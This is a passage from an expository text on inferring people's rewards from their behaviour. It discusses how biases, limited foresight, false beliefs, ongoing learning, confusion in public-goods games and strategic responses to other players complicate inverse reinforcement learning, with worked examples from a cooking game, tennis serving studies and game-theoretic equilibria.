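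Now suppose that the player values soup at 1 and helping at v, divides each reward by 1 plus its delay in steps, and doesn't foresee being tempted. At the crate, soup by the direct lane is worth 1/6 and helping is worth v/11, so choosing the long lane means v is more than 1.83. At the pot, soup is one step away and worth 1/2, while helping is four steps away and worth v/5, so stopping to cook means v is less than 2.5. So the player values helping at about two soups, even though they never help.

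That conclusion depends on the assumed form of discounting, and the player might instead enjoy the longer walk to the pot. The designer could test this by walling off the pot from the long lane. A tempted player should still take that lane and now deliver the onion, while someone who wants soup after a pleasant walk should mostly take the direct route.

A player's bias can make their preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a small world with a dangerous hole and two rewards. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the observer learns nothing about which one they prefer. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, but the observer has to know about the optimism to benefit from it. Skalse and Abate summarise the study's experiments as showing that a wrong model of the player's biases can cause large errors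 in the inferred reward, and that a more accurate model reduces them.

People have too many biases for a researcher to model them all by hand. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data instead. They used a differentiable planner, which a computer can gradually adjust to fit behaviour, just as it trains a neural network.

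Learning the planner could give better reward estimates than assuming the wrong one. But a differentiable planner only approximates exact planning, and switching to it reduced accuracy far more than learning the biases improved it. Shah and colleagues recommended a compromise for the foreseeable future, combining flexible learning with what researchers already know about human biases.

Learning a planner doesn't avoid the need for assumptions either. Armstrong and Mindermann mention two that such methods have used: that the player is close to noisily rational, so learning can start from that model and adapt it, and that the observer already knows the reward behind some of the behaviour. A game designer might meet the second condition by paying people according to a stated score. The designer could then learn a planner from how they pursue that score and use it to interpret their unpaid play.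 This would work only if people made the same kinds of mistakes when pursuing their own goals as when playing for money.

### How far ahead players look

Limited foresight affects nearly every game and can greatly change the inferred reward. In the two-step kitchen, assuming that players look ahead gave inferred rewards of 2.40 for soup and 2.08 for passing.

Now suppose the players consider only the immediate reward. Walking to the counter then seems worth 0 to a player at the pot, so the recorded 55-to-45 split between cooking and walking implies that soup is worth only ln(55/45), or 0.20. Passing is still worth 2.08, because the choice at the counter ends the round. From the same record, we would now infer that the players value giving away an onion about ten times as much as making soup.

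Researchers have therefore tried to measure directly how far ahead people plan. Van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) used a heuristic-search model of people's play in a board game. The model assumes that a player examines a limited number of moves ahead and uses a rough estimate for everything beyond them. Planning depth differs between people and can also change from moment to moment in one person, for example when time pressure makes planning shallower.

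Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, adapted adversarial IRL to account for people planning further ahead in some states than in others. They used data from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Their method trains several policies that share one reward function but add it up over different numbers of steps, from 2 to 10 in the crossing game. Each policy has its own learned estimate of what comes after those steps. A separate network sets the weight of each policy based on the current state.

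They tested the method on road layouts and traffic scenarios held out from training. The table gives the share of participants' actions that each method predicted correctly.

| Method | Road crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed depth of foresight | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depth that varies with the state | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, no reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

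Letting foresight vary clearly improved prediction, and the comparison with a single fixed depth suggests that part of the gain came from the variation itself. On new layouts of the same game, direct imitation still did better than every method that inferred a reward. On the highway, a simple rule based on the time left before a collision matched imitation's 79.4%.

The more realistic planner made less difference to the inferred reward. For the average participant, the rewards inferred by the new and standard methods had a correlation of about 0.75 in the crossing game and 0.86 in the highway game. Two training runs of the same method had correlations of about 0.80 to 0.85 in the crossing game and 0.83 to 0.88 in the highway game. In these games, then, changing the planner affected the reward only slightly more than rerunning the training did. This agreement is reassuring, but both methods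 could still be wrong, and the participants' true rewards aren't known.

The inferred reward is at least more than a copy of the behaviour. In the crossing game, Kim, Jeong and colleagues sorted situations into ten types by position on the road and how close the cars were. The reward favoured stepping forward over standing still in all ten, although participants stood still more often in six of them. We would expect this of people who want to cross but are waiting for a gap.

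It is less clear that the method measures foresight itself. Participants whose inferred depth varied less tended to be more anxious, but the correlation weakened from −0.30 to −0.23 and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for game score. The inferred depth of people with higher motor impulsivity, a tendency to act without thinking, changed more near other cars on the highway, but that measure of change was poorly reproducible between training runs. Kim, Jeong and colleagues call the inferred depth a proxy and suggest checking it by putting participants under time pressure. If the method works, their inferred depth should fall while the inferred reward stays the same.

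### Limiting the mistakes without modelling them

An observer may not know how players err but still be confident that they don't err by much. The method of Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, introduced in the previous section, uses that confidence to set an upper limit on how badly each player plays, and discards any reward under which a player would exceed the limit.

The limit on how badly players can be doing is a normative assumption, in Armstrong and Mindermann's terms. If it is tight enough, it rules out a player who hates soup and keeps making it by mistake, because that player would be doing terribly. It doesn't rule out a player who wants nothing, so Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues choose, from the remaining rewards, the one under which the players most outperform a deliberately poor baseline, such as random play.

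They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid where programs had to reach one corner and could use 20 portals as shortcuts. In the harder version, each program planned using only one of the portals. They measured how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under the inferred reward, where 0 is perfect. As the number of programs rose from one to 20, the shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum-entropy IRL, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

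Maximum-entropy IRL did badly because it assigns more reward to whatever players do more often. Almost every program walked past any given portal, so walking past looked like a preference. In an easier version, each added program accounted for one more portal than the last, and the twentieth accounted for all of them. Even with that expert included, the maximum-entropy shortfall was 0.330, compared with 0.002 for the new method.

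The comparison somewhat favours the new method, since the maximum-entropy version treated all the programs as equally reliable. The demonstrators were also programs that the researchers had designed to lack information. With human players, nobody can calculate the shortfall without knowing the true reward, so the limit has to be a guess. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues suggest starting with a loose limit and tightening it while checking the results on separate data. If the limit is too tight, the method discards the true reward.

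### Fitting preferences and mistakes together

Another option is to give preferences and mistakes separate parameters and fit both to the same record of play. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) did this in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, with three language models as the players, so their findings don't directly describe people. Using language models let them collect play in 500 scenarios for each game and instruct each player to have particular preferences.

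The games were social dilemmas lasting one to five rounds, in which a player chose a number from 0 to 10 and a partner followed a fixed rule. In one, players could contribute to a shared benefit. In another, they had to contribute enough to reduce the risk of a loss, and in the third they drew on a resource that could run out. The reward function had weights for the player's own payoff, the partner's payoff, the gap between them and an environmental outcome. Five further parameters described how the player chose:

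- β, as in noisy rationality
- a discount factor
- the probability of considering only the current round
- a tendency to repeat or avoid the previous action
- the probability of choosing completely at random

Many combinations of preferences, mistakes and limited planning can explain the same move. A low contribution could mean that the player cares little about the partner, ignores later rounds or discounts them heavily. Abels and colleagues used Bayesian inference to consider all such combinations, weighted by how well they fit. They also gave a higher prior probability to players who make few mistakes, so if two explanations fit equally well, the inference favours the one in which the move was deliberate.

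The joint model predicted choices in new scenarios better than a model that fitted preferences but assumed nearly perfect planning, and better than one that kept the instructed preferences and fitted only the mistakes. When Abels and colleagues applied a model fitted to one game to another game without refitting it, the model usually predicted choices at least as accurately as one that assumed the player followed its instructions perfectly.

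The instructions given to the language models provide a partial check on the inferred preferences. Across the three games, the correlations between instructed and inferred weights were 0.87 to 0.92. But for players told to care only about the environment (an instructed weight of 1), the average inferred weight was 0.99 in the game about avoiding a loss and 0.42 in the one about a shared resource. The models may have followed the instruction less closely in the resource game, or the inference may have mistaken part of their preference for something else. The instructions can't show which explanation is right, because a player may not value what it was told to value.

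Without instructed preferences, the language models that Abels and colleagues tested weighted both players' payoffs about equally in standard questionnaire-style choices, but gave almost no weight to the partner's payoff in the games. An unselfish player who is short-sighted might look selfish in a long game, so Abels and colleagues also looked at the final round, where there is nothing left to plan for. The models still earned more for themselves than the questionnaires predicted, so a failure to think ahead can't be the whole explanation. The same comparison would work with human players in any game that has a known last round.

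Abels and colleagues caution that fitting both sets of parameters doesn't rule out other ways of dividing behavior between preferences and mistakes. They also told every player exactly what rule the partner would follow. Without that information, a player who wrongly expected the partner to contribute nothing might contribute little, and the fitted model could mistakenly attribute this to selfishness.

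## Telling preferences from what players believe and are still learning

A player can choose carefully and plan well but still act against their own wishes because they have the facts wrong. Someone who never saw their partner's request for help behaves much like someone who saw the request and didn't care. Adjusting β or adding biases to the planner doesn't fix this, because the player's choice is sensible given what they believe. An observer therefore needs to know what the player expected an action to do before inferring a preference from it.

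### A request the player didn't see

Suppose the partner asks for an onion in every round. The player is busy watching the pot and notices only one request in five, but passes an onion whenever they notice a request. They therefore share 20% of the time, like the player in the first section. An observer who assumes that players see every request, and that β = 1, would again conclude that passing is worth −0.386, and would wrongly infer that the player dislikes helping.

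The record contains only the product of two rates:

rate of sharing = (share of requests noticed) × (rate of sharing when noticed)

If a player who hasn't noticed a request always cooks, each assumed rate of noticing gives a different value for passing:

| Requests noticed | Sharing when noticed | Inferred worth of passing (w) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | −0.386 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.59 |
| 25% | 80% | 2.39 |
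| 20% | 100% | No upper limit |

A designer could find out which row is right by making the request impossible to miss, for example by pausing the game until the player presses a key. The player's rate of sharing should then move to the figure in the middle column. In the cooking-game study, the researchers had no record of who saw the exclamation mark that signaled a request for help.

But what players notice depends partly on what they care about. A player who badly wants to help will look up from the pot more often. Rawat and Rust describe a method by Hoiles and colleagues (2020) that allows for this. It assumes that attention takes effort, and that people first decide how much attention to give and then act on what they perceive. The method infers both the reward and how much effort attention takes. Under this model, a player who misses four requests in five either finds it hard to look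 or doesn't much mind missing them.

### Every belief has a reward to match

The same problem arises in any game where actions have uncertain consequences. Write p(s′ | s, a) for the true transition rule and p̃(s′ | s, a) for what the player believes it to be. A noisily rational player's choices depend only on the Q-values, and the Q-values also fix the value V(s) of every state. An observer can therefore hold the Q-values at whatever fits the play, pick any belief at all, and solve for the reward:

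r̃(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × Σ p̃(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

A player with this reward and this belief would produce exactly the recorded play. If the observer wrongly assumes that the player knows the true rule, the error in the inferred reward is

inferred reward − true reward = γ × (value the player expected to follow − value that really follows on average)

So when a player overrates where an action leads, the observer concludes that they enjoy the action itself.

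In the two-step kitchen, the values of 2.40 for soup and 2.08 for passing depend on players knowing that they would reach the counter. If they wrongly believed that the clock would run out on half of their walks, their choice at the counter would be unaffected, so passing would still be worth 2.08 and being at the counter 2.20. But a player at the pot would value walking at only half of 2.20, or 1.10. Soup has to be worth 0.20 more than walking to explain the recorded 55–45 split between cooking and walking, so it would be worth 1.30. The same moves would then imply that players prefer passing onions to making soup.

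Rawat and Rust's count of the unknowns shows how little play can determine by itself. In a game with 10 states and 4 actions, the policy provides too few numbers to determine the 40 unknown rewards, even when the player's beliefs are known. Unknown beliefs add another 360 unknowns, because each of the 40 combinations of state and action has ten probabilities that add up to 1, nine of which can vary freely.

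The usual approach is to assume that players' beliefs are accurate, which economists call rational expectations. The observer then estimates the transition rule from the record and treats it as the player's own belief. This removes the 360 unknowns without testing what the players believed. Other beliefs, paired with other rewards, fit the play equally well, so a good fit is no evidence that the players' beliefs were accurate. Rawat and Rust call rational expectations a strong assumption. It is reasonable for beliefs about the rules of chess, but much less so for beliefs about what a stranger will do with an onion.

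Psychologists have instead tried inferring beliefs and desires together. In the "Bayesian theory of mind" of Baker and colleagues (2017), which Rawat and Rust also describe, an observer does this by treating people as planners who may act on false beliefs. The observer still needs some view of which beliefs are likely, but can at least base it on evidence, such as what a player could see from where they stood.

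An experimenter can also change what a player believes and see how their play changes. Suppose that cooking is worth 1 and a player passes half their onions, so passing must also be worth 1. They may value an onion the partner uses at 1 and be sure the partner will use it, or value it at 2 and think the chance is 50%. Suppose the game then displays a running count showing that the partner has used every onion so far. A player who was already sure learns nothing and keeps passing 50% of the time, while one who thought the chance was 50% should rise to 73%.

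### Tennis servers, whose reward is known

If the reward is known, an observer can infer players' beliefs from how they play. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) did this for some of the best players in the world, including Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal and Novak Djokovic. In each service game of a tennis match, one player serves every point, and the first player to have at least four points and a lead of two wins the game. The researchers assumed that the server gets a reward of 1 for winning the service game and 0 for losing it.

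Before each serve, the server decides whether to aim to the receiver's left, to the right or straight at the body. A server who always chose the same direction would be easy to predict, so players mix their choices. Game theory predicts that if both players mix optimally, every direction the server uses gives the same chance of winning the point. If serving left won more often, the server should do it more, until the receiver began to expect it and the advantage disappeared.

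Anderson and colleagues tested this on ten server-receiver pairs, using volunteers' shot-by-shot records of professional hard-court matches. They let the chance of success depend on the directions of the two previous first serves, an effect they call muscle memory. For nine of the ten pairs, they rejected the hypothesis that every serve direction gave the same chance of winning the point.

They then worked out how often each server would have won by choosing the best direction every time against a receiver who kept playing as before. Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Djokovic would have risen from 71% to 92%. These gains are large partly because tennis scoring magnifies small advantages. A server who wins 55% of points instead of 50% wins about 62% of service games. A real receiver would eventually notice the change and adjust, so the 92% measures how far the server was from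 the best reply at the time and isn't a forecast.

To explain the shortfall, Anderson and colleagues asked what the servers would have to believe for their choices to make sense. These beliefs concern the chance that a serve in each direction lands in and the chance of winning the rally if it does. A full list for one pairing has 1,788 probabilities, far too many to infer separately even with the reward known, so they described them with 32 parameters.

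If servers were planning to win the whole service game, their choices implied that they were much too pessimistic about their chances. Nadal would have had to expect to win 64% of his service games against Federer, when he actually won 79%. A model in which servers think only about the current point usually fitted better. Thinking this way barely reduces their chance of winning the game. With accurate beliefs, Federer would win 87.0% of service games against Djokovic by optimising each point and 87.7% by planning the whole game, compared with about 82% for the way he actually served. Anderson and colleagues conclude that most of the loss comes from wrong beliefs about which serves work, not from a failure to plan.

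That conclusion assumes that servers want only to win. Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, used the same source of match records but assumed instead that players perfectly maximise what they want, and that they may prefer winning a point through a rally to winning it with a single unreturned serve. Players choose how much risk to take when serving. A safer serve lands in more often and leads to more rallies, while a riskier one wins more points outright. Of 151 players, 119 served as if they put extra weight on winning rallies, and for 76 of them the weight was statistically significant. Without this preference, they would win about 0.4 percentage points more of the points on their serve, which Dupuy estimates is worth $33,000 in expected prize money at the US Open.

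One study assumes what players want and attributes departures from winning play to their beliefs, while the other assumes what players believe and attributes the departures to what they want. The studies examine different decisions, so they may both be right, but neither can rule out the other's kind of explanation using serves alone. Dupuy's supporting evidence is ambiguous in the same way. Top players spend about 90% of their training time on rallies, even though servers win roughly 45% of their points with an unreturned serve. They may enjoy rallies, or they may overestimate how much rallies matter.

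There is also some doubt about how far win rates depart from the theory. *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) examined nearly half a million serves from 3,000 matches and found that men's win rates were remarkably close to the theory, with women's somewhat less so. Anderson and colleagues think earlier tests missed differences in win rates because they pooled serves without regard to the preceding ones. When they removed muscle memory from their own model, they could reject equal win rates for only two of the ten pairings. The case for wrong beliefs therefore depends heavily on including muscle memory in the model.

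For eight of the ten pairings, the server's mix of directions also changed from one period of years to the next, while the chances of success showed no detectable change. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the players may have switched between equilibria, or may still have been learning and experimenting.

### Players who are still learning

Most people in a game study have had only minutes of practice. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning what they like or which actions bring reward. The learner sees the reward from each action, but the observer sees only the actions and the states in which the learner took them.

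Nothing can be proved about a learner who might learn in any way at all, so the analysis covers two kinds. The first is a "no-regret" learner, whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero. An observer can identify the best action by guessing that it's whatever the learner did last time. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a single repeated decision, following these guesses loses at most 1 more in total than the learner lost.

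But the observer can't learn how much a no-regret learner values anything else. The proof uses a learner who takes the same action in every round, which creates the same difficulty as a player who never errs. Someone who always cooks has no regret whether passing an onion is worthless or exactly as good as cooking, and watching for longer doesn't help the observer tell these cases apart.

The second kind of learner is noisily rational with respect to their current estimate of the rewards, which improves over time. Their total error may keep growing, but more slowly than the number of rounds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer can infer the rewards by counting how often the learner has chosen each action since the beginning and converting these frequencies into rewards with the usual noisy-rationality formula. The average error of the inferred rewards goes to zero as play continues.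 They prove a similar result for games with many states, where the observer recovers the Q-values instead.

This estimator pools early and late play, which seems to suggest that pooling is safe. It is safe only in the long run. Take the player from before who values a used onion at 2 and at first believes there is a 50% chance that the partner will use it. For 50 rounds they pass half their onions. They then realise that the partner uses every one, and from that point they pass 73%. An observer who assumes accurate beliefs throughout would infer the following:

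| Rounds used | Rate of sharing | Inferred worth of a used onion |
|---|---|---|
| First 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Next 50 | 73% | 2.00 |
| All 100 | 62% | 1.47 |
| First 1,000, pooled | 72% | 1.94 |

The estimate pooled over 100 rounds doesn't describe the player at any point in the game. Over 1,000 rounds, the early misunderstanding hardly affects the pooled estimate, but few studies record anyone for that long. It is better to estimate the reward separately for successive blocks of play and use only the blocks after the estimates settle. Early choices may also be experiments. Someone who passes an onion in the first minute may just want to see what the counter does.

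The cooking-game study shows that this advice can be hard to follow. Oliveira and colleagues used only the first minute of play, when the other chef's actions affected play the least but unfamiliarity with the game affected it the most.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' analysis also has limitations, some of which they list. Their second learner eventually knows the rewards perfectly, which people may never do. The observer has to know β, and the guarantee weakens when the learner rarely takes one of the actions. The theory models noisy choice but not exploration, so it doesn't cover a player who tries something out of curiosity. They leave open whether an observer of the second learner can do as well when judged by comparing the noisy policies that the true and inferred rewards produce. All their results are theorems, which they haven't tested on people.

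The assumption that players' beliefs end up accurate may be the most doubtful. A player who never passes because they think passing is pointless won't find out if they're wrong. If Anderson and colleagues are right, some of the best tennis players in history misjudged their own serves over hundreds of service games against the same opponent.

### Generosity or confusion

Economists and biologists have argued for years about whether people who give money away in experiments understand what they are doing. The usual setting is a public-goods game, in which typically four players each receive 20 tokens and can keep them or put them into a common pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so the group receives 1.6 in total while the contributor gets back only 0.4. Someone who cares only about their own income should contribute nothing, yet many people contribute.

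The standard interpretation is that contributors value what the others receive. Let λ be the altruism weight, or how much a player values another player's reward relative to their own. Contributing a token is then worth 0.4 for the player's own return plus 3 × 0.4 × λ for the other three, compared with 1 for keeping it. A player who understands the game and chooses well should contribute only if λ is above 0.5. But a player who mistakes the group's 1.6 for their own return would contribute everything even with λ = 0. An observer who assumes that players have accurate beliefs about the game would take this player for a strong altruist.

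Many players are "conditional cooperators", who contribute more when the others do. Experimenters identify them by asking each player how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the rest of the group. Conditional cooperation looks like a sense of fairness. *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, 2016) tested that interpretation by having people play with computers. The players knew that no other person would receive anything from the pot, so the term with λ disappears, and anyone who understood the game and wanted money should have contributed nothing.

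The players nevertheless divided into the same types as with human partners. According to *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*, about half were conditional cooperators, close to the usual share, and Ferraro and Vossler had found a similar result in 2010. This happened even though the players had to answer control questions meant to ensure they understood the instructions. Conditional cooperators were also more likely than free-riders to misunderstand the game. Burton-Chellew and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding can make players appear cooperative.

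When the selfish choice in a game is to give nothing, a player can only err by giving too much, so every error looks like kindness. An earlier experiment by Kümmerli, Burton-Chellew, Ross-Gillespie and West, discussed in Cognition and Culture's *A deflationary approach to economic games*, addressed this flaw by changing the payoffs so that contributing everything earned a player the most. Selfish and generous players should then both have given everything, but people still held some back. The researchers attribute this to a reluctance to choose extremes.

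Those who think players have social preferences can reply that conditional cooperators are not merely confused. When experimenters vary the return on contributions, these players match what others give only when contributing makes the group as a whole better off. Someone who misunderstood the payoffs would be unlikely to do this. The pattern suggests that they are following a social norm, which is still a preference about how to treat others, though a different one from valuing others' income.

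A second reply is that people who have spent their lives matching the generosity of others may keep doing so out of habit when their partner is a computer. In that case, giving to a computer doesn't prove that a player misunderstood the payoffs, or that such a misunderstanding is why the player gives to people. This reply is partly convincing, but it doesn't explain why conditional cooperators misunderstood the game more often than free-riders did.

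Even with repeated play, it is hard to tell whether players give because they are confused or because they are fair-minded. Contributions usually fall over the rounds, which could be because confused players learn that giving costs them money or because fair-minded players match others and give less as the others do. Generous groups also earn more, so a player who copies whatever seems profitable and a player who returns kindness can respond in the same way.

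The computer version is most useful for reward inference as a baseline. The difference between what people give to humans and what they give to computers measures concern for others better than the total they give, although it will be too low if people carry habits from playing with humans over to computers. The cooking-game study had no such baseline because every participant was meant to believe that the other chef was human. Telling a random half of them that the chef was a program would have provided one. If the Latino players in that half had still passed more onions than the White players, the difference between the groups might have had more to do with how they understood the bridge than with how much they cared about the other chef.

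## Telling preferences from responses to other players

A player who understands the game perfectly and cares only about their own soup may still pass onions to a partner, because the partner may do something useful in return. Replacing the partner with a program wouldn't rule out this motive if the program returned favours. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that the same behaviour can come from a wish to help, harm or manipulate others. A player might leave an onion on the counter as a gift, as half of a trade, or to block the square where the partner wanted to put down a bowl.

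### A favour that pays for itself

Suppose cooking an onion is worth 1 to a player, and passing it to a partner is worth 0 in itself. A partner who receives an onion does something worth 2 to the player in the next round 60% of the time, and a partner who doesn't receive one never does. With γ = 0.9, passing is worth 0.9 × 0.6 × 2 = 1.08, slightly more than cooking, and with β = 1 the player passes 52% of their onions. An observer who treats each round as separate would infer that the player values passing an onion in itself more than cooking it.

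The trade stops paying when the chance of repayment falls below 1/(0.9 × 2), or 56%. An experimenter can remove the chance altogether by announcing, as a round begins, that it is the last one. Three players who look identical before the announcement then behave differently:

| What passing is worth to the player | Passes in ordinary rounds | Passes in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| 1.08 in expected repayment | 52% | 27% |
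| 0.54 in repayment and 0.54 for the partner's sake | 52% | 39% |
| 1.08 for the partner's sake | 52% | 52% |

Even in the last round, when sharing can no longer earn future help, a player may pass an onion to repay the partner's earlier help. The experimenter can detect this by comparing last rounds after a helpful partner with last rounds after an unhelpful one. In the human cooking-game study, some participants could have shared in round 1 to get help later, if they expected to swap kitchens.

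The announcement has to come late because players who expect it will plan for it. If both players are selfish, never err, and know this about each other, neither will pass an onion in the last round. A favour in the round before won't be returned, so neither passes then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A selfish player who does pass onions must therefore expect the partner to be kind or careless, or to be hoping for favours in return too. The partner's behaviour also depends on what the partner expects of the player.

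### What an equilibrium assumes

Game theorists usually deal with this circle by assuming that everyone's expectations are correct. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's policy is a best reply to the policies the others follow, so nobody could gain by changing their policy alone. In a quantal response equilibrium, which the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, each player instead chooses actions by the noisy-rationality formula, with values that depend on how the others actually behave, including their mistakes. Because each player's formula depends on the others' policies, an equilibrium is a set of policies that satisfies all the formulas at once.

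A hiding game shows how much this matters for inferring rewards. One player, the hider, puts an onion in the left or right cupboard, and a second player, the seeker, searches one. If the seeker doesn't find the onion, the hider gains 2 if it was in the left cupboard, which is next to the stove, and 1 if it was in the right. The seeker loses whatever the hider gains.

In the Nash equilibrium, the hider uses the left cupboard a third of the time because the seeker looks there two-thirds of the time. An observer who ignored the seeker would conclude that the hider prefers the right cupboard, even though the left one is worth twice as much. In the quantal response equilibrium with β = 1, the hider uses the left cupboard 52.2% of the time and the seeker looks there 63.8% of the time. The same observer would conclude that the hider is nearly indifferent between the two.

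An observer who uses a Nash equilibrium has to assume that players never make mistakes and that they correctly anticipate one another. Quantal response equilibrium relaxes only the first assumption. Its players sometimes choose wrongly, but they know how often the others do, so the model still relies on the accurate beliefs that the tennis study by Anderson and colleagues called into question.

Assuming Nash equilibrium rather than quantal response equilibrium can reverse a conclusion about motives. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each claim a sum of money. Both receive the lower claim, with a bonus for whoever made it and a penalty for the other, so each has a reason to undercut. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, note that for some payoffs the Nash equilibrium is at the lowest claims while the quantal response equilibrium is almost entirely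 at the highest. An observer who saw high claims and assumed Nash play might infer that the players wanted to enrich each other. Quantal response equilibrium can explain the same claims if the players want money for themselves and their choices are slightly noisy.

### Noise that can explain anything

Quantal response equilibrium has fitted many laboratory games much better than Nash equilibrium. But *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2008) showed that a good fit to a single game may mean nothing. Even when the payoffs are known, quantal response can explain any behaviour in which every action has some chance of being played, if the observer is free to choose the form of the noise.

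A completely selfish player can appear generous if their mistakes have the right distribution. Goeree and colleagues, responding to an earlier draft, give a construction that also applies to the kitchen. Suppose cooking is worth 1 and passing is worth 0, yet the player passes 90% of their onions. This can happen if passing has a hidden extra appeal of +2 nine times in ten and −18 one time in ten. The extra averages zero, so it doesn't favour passing overall, but passing beats cooking whenever the extra is +2, which is 90% of the time.

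That noise affects only one of the two actions. Haile and colleagues prove that the trick also works when the extras have the same distribution for every action, as long as they can be correlated. The standard formula avoids both problems by assuming that each extra is drawn independently from the same distribution, which ensures that players choose better actions more often. Goeree and colleagues propose requiring directly that players choose better actions more often. They also require that every action have some chance of being chosen, that choice probabilities change smoothly with payoffs, and that an action become more likely when its payoff rises. Under these conditions, someone who passes 90% of their onions must value passing at least as much as cooking.

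The conditions help an experimenter who knows the payoffs. In reward inference, the noise is fixed and the payoffs are unknown, but a perfect fit is just as easy to get. As Haile and colleagues point out, the economist Steven Berry showed in 1994 that for any given noise distribution and any choice probabilities, some set of payoffs will match those probabilities. The log-policy reward from the section on identifiability is an example.

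Properly testing the theory requires several related games and an assumption about how the noise carries over from one to the next. Even then, an observer can often make the theory fit by changing the assumed reward. Haile and colleagues cite a 2003 study in which Goeree, Holt and Palfrey rejected the standard kind of noise in a matching game, then restored the fit by allowing players to dislike risk.

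### When one player's gain is the other's loss

With the noise fixed, zero-sum games are the easiest to infer rewards from, because both players' choices depend on the same payoffs. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) work out when play in such a game determines the rewards in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*.

In the hiding game, call the worth of a surviving onion x in the left cupboard and y in the right. The seeker looks left 63.8% of the time, so hiding left earns 0.362x on average and hiding right earns 0.638y. With β = 1, the difference must equal the logarithm of the hider's odds of going left, ln(0.522/0.478). The seeker's choices give a second equation in the same way:

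0.362x − 0.638y = 0.088

0.522x − 0.478y = 0.567

The solution is x = 2 and y = 1, up to rounding. The hider's moves revealed almost nothing by themselves, but they give the right answer once the observer also counts the seeker's moves.

If the players have m and n actions, their choices provide m + n − 2 equations. Liao and colleagues assume that the payoffs are a weighted sum of known features, and prove that the play determines the weights if and only if there are as many independent equations as weights. The hiding game has two of each. If a failed hiding attempt also carried an unknown penalty that differed by cupboard, there would be four unknowns and still only two equations. Their method would then return all the combinations of weights that fit, within a limit on the weights' size, rather than an arbitrary one.

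When the equations suffice, estimation takes the same two steps as Hotz and Miller's method, counting the players' choices and then fitting the weights. The bound on the squared error halves when the number of recorded rounds doubles, but it grows with the square of the number of actions, so games with many actions need much more data. Liao and colleagues extend the method to games with many states, first recovering the Q-values and then the rewards.

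All of this assumes that β is known. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes a way to estimate β and the rewards together, but it requires assuming the overall size of the reward weights. Some assumption like this is unavoidable because play determines only the product of β and the rewards.

The zero-sum assumption allows researchers to infer one player's rewards from the other's choices, but it also rules out any goodwill between the players. Someone playing chess with a child may make weak moves on purpose, and a method that assumes the game is zero-sum has to treat those moves as mistakes.

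### Separating altruism from a player's own wants

Villin and Dimitrakakis drop that assumption and make the degree of goodwill one of the unknowns. Each player i has an intrinsic reward, r_i, for what they want for themselves, and an altruism weight, λ_i. The reward they pursue is

R_i = r_i + λ_i × (the average of the other players' intrinsic rewards)

A negative weight describes a player who wants the others to do badly. If everyone has λ = −1, the game becomes zero-sum, and if both players in a two-player game have λ = 1, they want exactly the same things.

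The model relies on the strong assumptions that players know one another's intrinsic rewards and that each player's λ is the same towards everybody. For their theorems, Villin and Dimitrakakis also assume that the observer sees a quantal response equilibrium and knows β.

One group of players isn't enough to find λ. Suppose Ana passes 40% of her onions to Ben, which with β = 1 and cooking worth 1 means that passing is worth 0.6 to her. There is no chance of repayment, and the observer knows that Ben values an onion at 2. Ana may care about Ben, or she may simply enjoy passing things. She may even enjoy passing so much that she does it although she would prefer Ben to go without. These explanations give different predictions if Ana is then paired with Cal, who values an onion at only 1:

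| Ana's own enjoyment of passing | Ana's λ | Passes to Ben | Passes to Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 40% | 33% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 1.2 | −0.3 | 40% | 48% |

In practice, the observer doesn't know how much Ben and Cal value onions either, and has to infer it from their play, which may also reflect their feelings about their partners. So the observer needs to see every player with more than one partner. For three people who play in pairs, the three pairings can be enough.

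The general theorem covers groups of n players drawn from a pool of n + 1. If the observer sees each player in two groups that differ enough, the play determines every altruism weight exactly and every intrinsic reward up to a constant. The test for sufficient difference is essentially the same as the test for two sets of rules in the section on identifiability, except that the partners change instead of the rules.

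The proof shows that no other error can hide a wrong λ for one player. Changing that player's intrinsic reward doesn't work, because the two groups would need different corrections. Rescaling the partners' rewards could cancel the error, but the new rewards would no longer fit the partners' own choices. Potential shaping can't cancel it either, since the two groups together rule out everything except a constant shift. The argument assumes that the partners' rewards vary from state to state, because if Ben had no preferences, an observer couldn't tell whether Ana cared about him.

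The transition rule includes the partners' reactions, so the model counts an expected return favour as a benefit to the player and not as altruism. This requires the state to record whatever the partners react to, such as who helped whom.

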